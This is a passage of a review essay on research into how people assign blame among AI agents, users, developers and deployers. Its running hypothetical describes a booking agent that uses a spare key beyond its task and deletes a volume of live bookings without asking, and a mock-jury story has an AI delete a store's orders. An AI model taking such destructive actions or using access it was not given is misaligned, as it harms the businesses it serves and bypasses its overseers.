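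The fourth experiment added a developer who was at fault. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not done enough testing. Participants thought the developer in the first version was better able to foresee the harm (81 compared with 62), but they blamed the developer about equally in both. They may not excuse a developer for being unaware of a danger it failed to look for. Because the developer did something wrong in both versions, the experiment didn't measure how much people would blame a careful developer.

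When Henry had asked only for money, adding the developer reduced his blame from 50 points to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. Henry's blame fell even though he went grocery shopping in the new story while the AI worked unsupervised. The new story also left out his political campaign, and that omission may have made him look less selfish. Henry received 45 points in the first experiment, where the story also left out the campaign, so the developer's presence may explain only part of the drop.

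In the fifth experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a component that carried it out. When Henry had asked only for money, participants blamed the acting component somewhat more than the planner. That ranking could mislead a reviewer who wants to prevent another theft, because a new acting component given the same plan would steal from the same accounts. Henry's blame also fell to 28. An incident report that describes each part of an agent in detail might therefore make the agent's user look less blameworthy without adding any information about the user.

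These experiments provide direct evidence about AI agents, but only from lay people reading versions of one dramatic crime. The booking agent deleted data by mistake, and nobody in the story ordered or wanted the loss. The results therefore apply better to the agent's choice of how to get past the login than to its mistake about what the volume held.

### The option to take over

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports that people hold a human more responsible for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken over, even when the human lacked the time or ability to do so.

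*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two drivers. Half were told that the car had no manual mode. The other half were told that it had one but the owner had chosen to let the car drive. Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both cases, but less so when the owner could have driven. The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot that tried to remove a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumor, and a stock-picking robot that lost a widow's savings.

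In a later experiment with 454 Americans, manual mode made the human seem more of a cause of the accident and made it easier to imagine that the human could have prevented it. Both judgments were associated with greater blame. This is consistent with people blaming the human because they see more control, but it is also consistent with blame validation, in which people blame first.

In a sample of 97 Americans, most still preferred an autonomous car with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself. An engineer might likewise welcome a stop button on a coding agent, then receive more blame for a deletion that finished before anyone could have pressed it. If the findings about manufacturers carry over, the agent's developer would receive less blame for that deletion because it had provided the button.

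A driver in a partly automated car is in much the same position as a person supervising an AI agent, since both watch a system that usually works and must step in when it fails. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people to read about such a driver. The car drives itself successfully for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

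Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware of the road and so less able to avoid the crash. But their ratings of that ability did not significantly affect how responsible they held the driver. Even at the top of the 99% confidence interval, they would have held a driver who seemed 30 points less able only about seven points less responsible. Participants held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than attentive ones, and did not clearly distinguish drivers who had chosen to read the news from those whose minds had wandered. They held the driver at least 55 points more responsible than the car or the manufacturer, and did not shift any responsibility to either when the driver seemed less able.

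Beckers and colleagues distinguish having the means to take over, such as a steering wheel, from being able to do so in time. They argue that drivers' responsibility should not exceed their ability, and that people often fail to stay alert when they supervise automation for long periods. Participants could reasonably reply that a driver who reads the news is responsible for becoming unable to react, but that argument is much weaker for a driver whose mind wandered during a monotonous trip. Participants also rated "responsibility," which could include a driver's duties as well as blame.

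In other cases people excuse the person supervising. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*, the psychologist Doug Gillan and colleagues showed 164 people several workplace accidents. Participants usually blamed the human if the human was operating the robot, and the robot if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. One possible reason this differs from Beckers and colleagues' result is that their car asked for help. The request made it the driver's job to take over, whether or not the driver could. An agent that asks for approval just before deleting a volume might similarly shift blame to the engineer.

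People can receive more punishment for a bad outcome because they had a choice, even when they chose well. In *Why we forgive what can't be controlled*, Martin and Cushman (2016) described a doctor with two possible treatments for a patient's hearing problem, one with a 66% chance of full recovery and the other with a 33% chance. The doctor could publish a prestigious paper if the treatment failed, which gave the doctor a selfish reason to choose the worse one. Some participants read that the doctor chose the better treatment, and others read that an allergy ruled out the worse one. When the better treatment failed, participants recommended more punishment for the doctor who had a choice, even though they thought that doctor had the better character. Martin and Cushman found that choice increased punishment by making the doctor seem more of a cause of the outcome, without making the harm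 seem more intended.

An engineer who carefully picked the safest agent on the market might therefore be blamed more for a failure than a colleague whose employer required the same product. This is an inference from a medical story, but it illustrates how evidence of a good decision can increase blame for the person who made it.

### Perceived intent and the size of the loss

Signs of intention can also raise estimates of the damage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked people about a company whose employees lost part of their pay after the chief executive made a bad investment. The lost pay was the same for all participants, but some read that the investment was a mistake and others that the executive had made it deliberately to get employees to work harder. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame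 Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, there were 80 participants, and those who read that the harm was intentional rated it 39% higher on average than the others did.

In another experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage and then briefly saw a list of the costs, which added up to $2,862. Those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated the total at $5,120 on average, compared with $2,753 in the other group. The overestimate persisted when participants could earn money for being accurate. Scientific American says the other group read about an accidental diversion, while the Association for Psychological Science says they read about a drought. If it was a drought, the difference could partly reflect having a human to blame at all, and the experiment with the executive would be a cleaner test of intent.

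*Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* reports that a motive to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015) then measured that motive through people's behavior. After an intentional harm, participants were more likely to choose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks, and they put more effort into blaming.

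Legal professionals show a similar pattern. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group all rated intentional harms as more severe than equivalent accidental harms. Judges and attorneys rated the accidental harms as less severe than the comparison group did, but rated the intentional ones about the same. The gap between the two ratings was therefore larger among the legal professionals, though the experiment concerned harm done by people.

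If the effect extends to AI agents, it could distort a review's recommendations as well as its findings about blame. The booking firm needs an estimate of the hotels' losses to decide how much to spend on preventing another deletion. A reviewer who believes the agent deleted the bookings deliberately might overestimate those losses, and the firm might then spend too much on preventing deletions and too little on more common, less dramatic failures. Adding up the hotels' invoices before anyone discusses intent would partly guard against this.

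### What an agent's own words might do

Agents often describe their work in the first person. The booking agent's log might include "I decided to delete the volume to clear the error," and some agents write a confession when a user asks what went wrong. Such sentences make the agent sound like someone who considered the options and meant to act. They could lead reviewers to see more intent, and so to assign more blame and give higher estimates of the harm.

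The closest direct evidence concerns how other people describe an AI system. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.," whose dangerous cure for a cold put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other it was a tool that had generated the recommendation. On average, students rated the AI's responsibility at about 50 out of 100 in both versions. But students with little experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible if they read the first version. The wording had no such effect on students with more experience.

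In the statistical model, the active wording also appeared to reduce the responsibility assigned to the company. But the company's simple average was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 compared with 69, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Petersen and Almor also describe earlier research by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people who read about a restaurant accident blamed Mrs. Smith more, and held her liable for more money, if "she toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled." In separate research, factory workers found a robot more humanlike when it was named Paul and described as waiting "patiently," but technology students did not. Engineers who review agent failures may therefore be less affected by such language than the managers or customers who read their reports.

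An agent's first-person language could affect reviewers more than a narrator's wording, because they may read it as testimony from the agent they are judging. It could also affect them less, if they are used to chatbots saying "I" and ignore it. The experiments on wording don't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same log with either "I decided to delete the volume" or "delete command issued after login failure," and asking them about intent, blame and the cost of the damage.

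Sometimes the words are relevant evidence. A note written before the deletion that reads "this volume holds live bookings" shows that the information was available to the agent when it acted. The word "decided" adds little, since the log would already show which command the agent ran. An explanation written afterward is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce "I panicked" whether or not anything like panic led to the command.

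### When control is a fair test of blame

Control is a fair reason to blame a person if they knew or could have known what was about to happen and had the time and authority to respond. An approval prompt might give the engineer only the authority. If the prompt reads "Run cleanup command?" without naming the volume, and it is the eightieth that day, the engineer's click is weak evidence of carelessness. People who blame the engineer anyway create what writers on automation call a moral crumple zone, in which a human with little control takes the blame for a system's failure.

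An earlier choice can still justify blame when someone had no control at the last moment. Dinerstein mentions the legal principle of *actio libera in causa*, which holds people accountable for an offense if they willingly got themselves into the situation that led to it, as drunk drivers do. An engineer who switched off the approval prompts to save time had plenty of opportunity to think about it. But the earlier choice justifies blame only if it was a bad one given what the person knew. Letting a car drive is not reckless if the car drives better than its owner, and assigning a routine task to an agent with a good record may not be either.

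An agent's action can look like a free choice when its training and permissions produced it. Suppose the log shows that the booking agent considered asking for help but used the key instead. Its developer may have trained it with rewards for finishing tasks and none for stopping to ask, and the booking firm then left a key that could delete live data within its reach. Martin and Cushman cite a 2014 experiment by Phillips and Shaw in which people blamed someone less for a harmful act if another person had manipulated them into it deliberately rather than unintentionally. By analogy, people might excuse an agent more if its developer had deliberately trained it to take risks than if the habit was a side effect of training, but this would need to be tested with AI systems.

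A good objection to excusing an agent because of its training is that upbringing and work pressure shape human choices too, and people don't usually excuse a careless engineer for having had an impatient teacher. If having causes removed control, nobody would control their choices. It is more useful to ask whether another party shaped the choice and could reasonably have shaped it differently. A teacher has little influence over what an engineer does twenty years later, while the developer and the booking firm can change the agent's training and permissions this week.

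Investigators could rerun the booking task many times with a narrower key, or with an instruction to ask before deleting anything, to see how much the agent's apparent choice depended on its setup. They can't test a person's choice this way. If the agent deletes the volume in most runs with the original key but in almost none of the others, investigators should give little weight to the word "decided" in the log. That result would also strengthen the case against whoever had a duty to restrict the key, if they could have foreseen the danger, but it would not settle whether the agent itself can be at fault.

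## Whether machines are blamed and punished more or less than people

Suppose a human contractor, like the booking agent, had found the spare key, mislabeled the live volume as test data and deleted it. The mistakes and the loss would be the same, so a reviewer who judged the contractor and the agent differently would need a reason. Some reasons are good. A contractor can learn from a reprimand, whereas an agent may need its developer to retrain it, and copies of it may be running at thousands of other firms. But it is a distortion to judge the agent more harshly or mildly merely because it is a machine.

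People often blame a machine if an experimenter asks them to. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw simulated drone flights with an AI's help and seemed to treat it as a moral agent, although most philosophical theories reserve that status for beings with the capacities of an adult human. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans for the same act.

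### Crashes involving automated cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, report five studies of hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver steered while a second monitored and could take over. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. When both should have swerved and neither did, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

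The size of that difference varied a lot between studies. On a 100-point scale, it was about 17 points in the first two studies, which recruited participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It was 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article. When a polling firm repeated the newspaper study with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the difference fell to less than 3 points. The effect may therefore be small among the general public.

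Sharing control with a human also seems to have reduced the blame the machine received. Participants gave the machine 76 points of blame when it was the car's only driver, 60 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it, and 49 when it was monitoring a human. These scores combine ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it, so it's unclear whether blame fell for the car, the company, or both.

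A year later, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reported the opposite result. Participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The 198 participants in one study and 317 in another each read several crash stories, with either all human or all machine drivers and only one driver per car. They blamed both kinds of driver most for errors in simple situations, less in unfamiliar ones, such as having to cross the center line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle, and least in complex ones. The researchers had expected participants to be somewhat lenient toward machines in unfamiliar situations, which are hard for machines, but they were not.

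Franklin and colleagues' participants thought a mistake was slightly more likely when a machine was driving, so it seems unlikely that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. People might still hold machines to a higher standard than they expect them to meet. Participants who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, which fits this idea, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

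Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to imagine investigating a collision between another car and either a taxi or a self-driving car. The opening description was deliberately vague, and participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver, by 64 points to 60. They then learned five facts, one at a time: whether the driver or car had intended the crash, had wanted it, could have foreseen it, could have prevented it, and had tried to prevent it. After that, they blamed the two about equally.

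This experiment comes closer than most to an incident review, because participants started with little information and received evidence gradually. They may have filled the gaps in the opening description with assumptions about machines, then dropped those assumptions once they had facts. If so, a reviewer's opinion of an agent is more likely to reflect prejudice about machines before they read the logs than after. Although participants blamed the driver and the car equally, they gave the company behind the self-driving car 68 points of blame and the taxi driver's company 35.

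### Choosing who dies

Most crash stories contain an obvious mistake, but in a moral dilemma somebody may die whatever the agent does. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, by Scheutz and Malle, describes an experiment that Malle and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a runaway train will kill four coal miners unless a repairman or a repair robot diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Scheutz and Malle then gave 199 people a new version that made it clear that hitting the one miner was what would slow the train and save the others. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) told 195 undergraduates a similar story about a railway worker or an AI program and a trolley heading for five people. All three experiments measured blame on a 100-point scale.

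| Experiment | What the human or machine did | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues' 2015 mine story | Sacrificed one to save four | 60 | 40 |
| | Did nothing | 12 | 29 |
| Scheutz and Malle's new version | Sacrificed one to save four | About 42 | About 42 |
| | Did nothing | About 22 | About 22 |
| Zhang and colleagues' trolley story | Either (the choice made no clear difference) | 32 | 44 |

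In the 2015 experiment, participants blamed the human far more for acting than for doing nothing, while the robot's choice affected its blame much less. This may be because people expect a machine to save the larger number of people. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. The results for robots are inconsistent, though, because the 2015 robot received somewhat more blame for acting.

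A few changes in wording removed the difference between human and robot. The new version stressed that the death was a means of saving the others and also referred to miners who "can be saved," so Scheutz and Malle cannot tell which change mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' trolley story, the machine received more blame whatever it did. In a version where the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, participants blamed whoever did the pushing, and it no longer mattered whether that was a human or an AI.

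Social roles may also affect blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) describes a study by Malle and colleagues of a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot much more for canceling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Malle and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see a machine as part of a social structure. A pilot who cancels a strike fails to do what the military expects of a pilot, and people may not think an AI has a comparable duty. The machine's label also mattered, as 72% of participants felt comfortable making moral judgments about an "AI agent," but only 51% were comfortable blaming an "autonomous drone."

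People do not always want machines to save the most people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, that used rescue stories in which the rescuer had to act. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident.

Experiments based on dilemmas apply poorly to most agent failures. The booking agent did not have to choose between two harms, because it could have stopped and asked for a working login. The experiments are more relevant when both options are harmful, such as when an agent must either shut down a payment system or let a suspected fraud continue.

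### Robots, therapists and broken rules

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared how people blame a robot, a human and a company. The study varied whether each knew it would cause harm and whether the harm occurred. Knowledge mattered most for all three. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. They blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not. People usually blame other people more when harm occurs, so this result needs an explanation before anyone applies it to agents that destroy data.

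In Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado's *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, 298 people read about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. The therapist was either a human on a helpline or an AI, and was caring, followed a script or was cold. Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally at each level of empathy. But when the therapist followed a script or was cold, they thought the human was better able to foresee the outcome than the AI. In the path model, a party less able to foresee harm should receive less blame, so equal blame may mean that participants judged the AI more harshly. Some participants said a computer program couldn't be culpable, while others listed what it should have done differently.

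Participants also spread blame more widely in the AI case. When the human therapist was cold, they blamed him much more than the person who had trained him, but they made no such distinction between the AI therapist and its developer. Comparing only the two therapists would not have shown this.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied cases where a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed one, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous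 to human moral standards.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and a study of this size could easily miss a gap of two or three points, like the one in Awad and colleagues' national sample. But if the true gap is that small, whether a human or a machine made the mistake will matter much less to a reviewer than the mistake itself.

### What might reconcile the results

The two main car papers conflict less than they seem to. Franklin and colleagues' machines drove alone, while the machines in Awad and colleagues' central comparison shared the driving with a human. When Awad and colleagues kept the machine's behavior the same and changed its partner, participants blamed the machine 11 to 15 points less if the partner was a human than if it was another machine. Participants may have felt that a human who could have saved the pedestrian had a stronger duty to do so.

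Meier and colleagues' third study complicates this explanation, because blaming one party reduced blame for the other even when the other was human. But the human and machine in their stories acted independently, whereas one driver in Awad and colleagues' cars was supposed to monitor the other. A duty to supervise might draw blame toward the human, though neither set of experiments directly compared supervised and independent machines. Most workplace agents have a user who is at least nominally in charge, so they are more like Awad and colleagues' cars.

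People's judgments of a machine can also depend on whether they have just judged a human. In Scheutz and Malle's experiment, each participant judged both, in random order. Of those who judged the robot first, 33% thought it was wrong for it to sacrifice the miner, compared with 24% of those who had just judged a human for the same act. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought the human's inaction was wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. The researchers speculate that people expect more of a human after seeing a robot fail to act. Participants did not rate blame for the second agent, so these figures cover only wrongness. Still, they suggest that a reviewer who had recently dealt with a careless contractor might judge the booking agent differently from one who had not.

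Some of the disagreement could come from the questions participants were asked. In Zhang and colleagues' trolley story, the AI received 12 more points of blame than the human, but participants did not think its behavior was significantly more wrong. Stuart and Kneer likewise found larger differences for blame than for wrongness. This makes sense if, as Malle and colleagues argue, wrongness is about the act and blame is about whoever did it. But this can't explain why Zhang and colleagues found more blame for the machine than for the human while Stuart and Kneer found less, since both asked about blame. It also doesn't fit the 2015 mine experiment, which found differences in wrongness as well.

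Feelings about machines might affect judgments less when a rule has clearly been broken. Meier and colleagues' results support this, as do Awad and colleagues' results for crashes in which only one driver made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues' study is the main exception, because its drivers made clear mistakes and people still blamed the machines more.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a collection of more than 80 experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Stojilović and colleagues' data partly fit this pattern, since learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for the human and 6 for the car. Stuart and Kneer's result doesn't fit, because a harmful outcome lowered blame for the robot.

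Researchers have done less to test how much the setting matters. Qiao and colleagues note that studies of cars often find more blame for AI, while a study of air crashes found more for humans. These studies also differ in their stories, participants and measures, so the setting may not explain the difference. Another possible explanation is whether the human or machine could have foreseen the harm. Stojilović and colleagues describe a study of six driving stories in which participants blamed the human more than the automated car only once, when a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. Its researchers argued that only a human would have understood that a stopped bus means people may be crossing. If people apply the same reasoning to office work, they might excuse an agent for missing something any employee would know, such as that a firm has no reason to keep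 40,000 real names in a test database.

Meier and colleagues' explanation that people treat autonomous machines like humans also needs a direct test. An experiment would have to vary how autonomous the machine seems and, at each level, compare it with a human who seems equally autonomous.

### Machines that seem to have minds

The results may also be mixed because people imagine different things when they read "AI" or "robot." Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with a mind. Psychologists usually divide it into agency (thinking, planning and self-control) and experience (feeling).

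*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing more of a mind in an AI leads people to blame it more and others less. In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. They then divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI less than 8% on average. Participants who saw more agency or experience in the AI gave it a larger share (correlations of 0.36 and 0.39) and gave the company a smaller one.

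In a second study with 163 participants, Joo tested whether mind perception was the cause by describing the AI to some of them as a person. The AI, "Tay," decided who would get COVID-19 vaccines first, and was described as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and whose favorite movie was *Star Wars*. Participants who read this description rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 among those who did not. Participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, and those who read the description did not blame the company less. Their average rating of its fault was slightly higher, though not significantly.

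In a third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame, this time in a case where an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Calling the AI Tony and describing it as a fun-loving guitarist that could make intentional decisions raised its share from 6% to 10%. The company's share fell from 29% to 23%.

The evidence that the AI's share of blame rose is more convincing than the evidence that the company's share fell. When shares have to add up to 100%, more for the AI must mean less for someone else, so the format itself may have produced the company's drop. Joo also used one-tailed tests in the third study, which count only differences in a predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, neither change would be statistically significant, and Joo had not predicted in advance which party would benefit.

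The descriptions of Tay differed in wording as well as personality. One group read that Tay "determined" the order of vaccinations, while the others read that a program "was used to determine" it. Petersen and Almor's experiment with Dr. A.I. suggests that such wording can affect blame by itself, at least among people with little experience of AI. An incident report that calls an agent by name and makes it the subject of every active verb could have both effects at once.

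The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues offers evidence against a strong role for mind perception. About a third of participants gave some fault to an AI system, but believing that AI systems have minds was only weakly correlated with doing so (about 0.1, which accounts for about 1% of the variation). However, participants rated the AI systems they use every day, not the one in the story. A juror could believe that chatbots have no feelings and still respond to a story about a guitarist named Tony. The two results are compatible if a particular system's description matters more than people's general beliefs about AI.

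Findings also differ on whether agency or experience matters more. In Joo's first study, experience predicted responsibility more strongly than agency did. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* reports that people judge machines more like humans when the machines seem to have more agency, but not when they seem to have more experience.

People who work with a human-like machine may also blame it less. Gall and Stanton had 31 people guide simulated aircraft with an AI teammate that had either a human or a mechanical appearance, and a military rank below, equal to or above their own. Participants accepted more of the blame for failures when the teammate was human-like and low-ranking. The study was small, but participants were judging their own team's failure, as the engineer at the booking firm would be. People might be more protective of a friendly assistant they have worked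 with than of a stranger's AI they have only read about.

### The wish to punish a machine

People who blame machines may also want to punish them, although it is unclear what would count as punishing an AI agent. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap." According to *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), Danaher argues that people naturally look for a culpable wrongdoer to punish whenever they see harm. When a robot causes the harm, it is not a suitable target, and perhaps no human did anything bad enough to deserve the punishment people want. Danaher warns that people may then punish a scapegoat or lose respect for the law.

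The booking case could produce a retribution gap. Hotel owners who lost two days of trade might want someone to suffer for it, but the agent may be unable to suffer, and the engineer may have followed every rule. According to the theory of the intuitive prosecutor, an unpunished offense makes angry people harsher toward others. The gap could therefore make people harsher in other cases, if they see the failure as a serious offense and feel that somebody has escaped justice.

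Feier and colleagues mention a possible example. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in the state attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. But the attackers may have objected to companies testing cars on their streets, so punishing someone for Herzberg's death might not have satisfied them.

Another philosopher, Steven Kraaijeveld, accepts that people have retributive feelings about such cases but denies that the feelings justify punishing anyone. He argues that a robot is not an eligible target for moral blame, so people should try to control the urge instead of looking for someone to punish. On this view, hotel owners' anger gives the firm no reason to dismiss the engineer, though it may be a reason to explain the review's findings to them carefully.

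People's attitudes seem inconsistent. In *The conflict between people's urge to punish AI and legal systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish automated agents but doubted that punishment would work. They may have wanted to punish for no purpose they could name, or they may have understood "punish" loosely, to include switching off a dangerous machine. Only the first would be evidence for Danaher's gap, because switching the machine off would satisfy people who wanted it off. Nguyen and colleagues summarize related work by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more.

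Other research suggests that people are less angry at machines than at people. Feier and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Bigman and colleagues, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, which found weaker outrage when an algorithm discriminated by age, race or gender than when a person did. This may be because people don't attribute a prejudiced motive to an algorithm. In *Blame games* (2025), 250 participants reacted more negatively to a human's error than to an AI's, whether the error was minor or serious. The difference was smaller among those who thought AI had more capacity for experience.

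If outrage at machines is generally weaker, the retribution gap will be smaller than Danaher feared. Weaker outrage also has a drawback, because anger can lead people to demand repairs. A hiring program that rejects older applicants harms them as much as a prejudiced manager would, but if fewer people complain about the program, the company has less reason to fix it.

### Punishing the person who delegates

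People may also go easier on someone who gave the work to a machine. Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 participants in a German university laboratory in 2019, using real money. Participants solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The experimenters programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room did.

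Participants then decided how much to add to or subtract from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to 40 units (four euros) either way. They gave an answer for each possible choice and outcome. The averages were all positive, so even people whose choice had turned out badly received a small reward on average.

| Whose work determined the pay | Average reward after a good outcome | Average reward after a bad outcome |
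|---|---|---|
| *Group with a human delegate:* the decision-maker's own | 20.28 | 7.29 |
| The human delegate's | 20.94 | 8.26 |
| *Group with an algorithm:* the decision-maker's own | 23.78 | 8.53 |
| The algorithm's | 27.00 | 12.96 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a human made a difference of about one unit, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines.

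The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the machine's advantage of 4.43 units is reliably larger than the human delegate's advantage of about one unit. A rough calculation from the published results suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. When things went well, participants were also somewhat more generous to those who used the algorithm, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They may have approved of using it whatever the outcome.

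Few participants seem to have tried to take advantage of this leniency. In the algorithm group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues warn that companies might be more strategic once they learn that machines attract less punishment.

The result seems to conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding that a human who shares a car with a machine receives more of the blame. But the human driver in those stories missed a chance to prevent the death, while a participant who delegated the puzzles had nothing further to do. By analogy, the booking firm's engineer might benefit from handing the cleanup to an agent, but only if nobody expected the engineer to supervise it.

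Much of this evidence is older than today's AI agents. The mine experiment dates from 2015, Awad and colleagues began collecting data in 2017, and Joo's participants answered in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Many participants probably imagined a robot or a hidden algorithm rather than software that reads a company's files and explains its decisions in fluent English. Newer studies have retested parts of the pattern with AI therapists and other autonomous machines. In Carro and Lagnado's role swap, an AI that obeyed an order to hack a bank received far less blame than a human who did the same. None of these studies compares a person with a current AI agent that makes the same mistake at work, and none repeats the delegation experiment with such an agent.

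## How people divide blame among user, deployer, developer and system

After the booking failure, the firm might ask reviewers who was at fault, using a form that lists the engineer, the firm, the agent's developer and the agent. Reviewers could rate each party separately or divide 100 points among the four. The choice affects what the answers mean, especially if someone later removes the agent from the list because it can't be held at fault.

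### Separate ratings and shares of 100 points

When reviewers rate each party's blame separately, one who thinks everyone behaved badly can give all four parties 80 out of 100, and a more forgiving colleague can give all four 10. If they had to divide 100 points among the parties, both would give each party 25, so shares don't measure the total amount of blame. Dividing points also means that a reviewer who raises the agent's share by ten points after reading the logs has to take ten points from the other parties, even if the logs contain nothing in their favor. Anyone who sees only the final numbers could mistake a party's lower share for evidence that the party had been careful.

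Courts need to assign shares of blame because they have a fixed loss to divide. A review meant to prevent another deletion doesn't need shares, because it can recommend both narrowing the key's permissions and adding a confirmation step, and the first doesn't make the second any less useful.

Adding a machine to a group does not necessarily reduce the total responsibility people assign to it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), participants in the United States, Japan and Germany held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. A form that records only each party's share of responsibility could not have shown this.

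People can still compare the parties when they rate each one separately, though only dividing blame into shares forces one party's blame to fall when another's rises. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) suggests that asking about two parties together may prompt such comparisons, and that people might blame each party more if they judged it alone. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, which used separate ratings, people blamed the user less when the story included a negligent developer.

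### A mock jury that could blame the AI

An AI system is never a party to a real case, so real verdicts cannot show how much fault jurors would assign to it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 199 Americans online in 2026, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as mock jurors. Participants first had to pass a training exercise that taught them to judge fault by asking whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether such harm was foreseeable.

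Each juror judged two of four stories, each involving a victim, a user, an AI system and the company that both developed and deployed it. In one story, which resembles the booking case, the owner of an electronics store shares a web server with a neighbor who runs a restaurant. The store owner manages the server but leaves the files unlabeled and ignores two emails recommending free backups. The neighbor gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website, without mentioning the store's data. The AI finds that the server is full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking, costing the store $100,000.

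In the other stories, a scammer uses a fan's cloned recordings of an influencer's voice to fake a kidnapping, a man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan while also fasting on a friend's advice, and an AI system reveals parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded to it.

The jurors divided fault three times. In the first round, they could assign some of it to the AI. Before the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide all 100 points among the victim, the user and the company. Before the third, they learned how their percentages would determine who paid whom.

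Of the 190 jurors who passed the reading checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors were much more likely to fault the AI when it had clearly contributed to the harm. They gave it some fault in 37% of judgments about the deleted data and 40% of those about the novel, compared with 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

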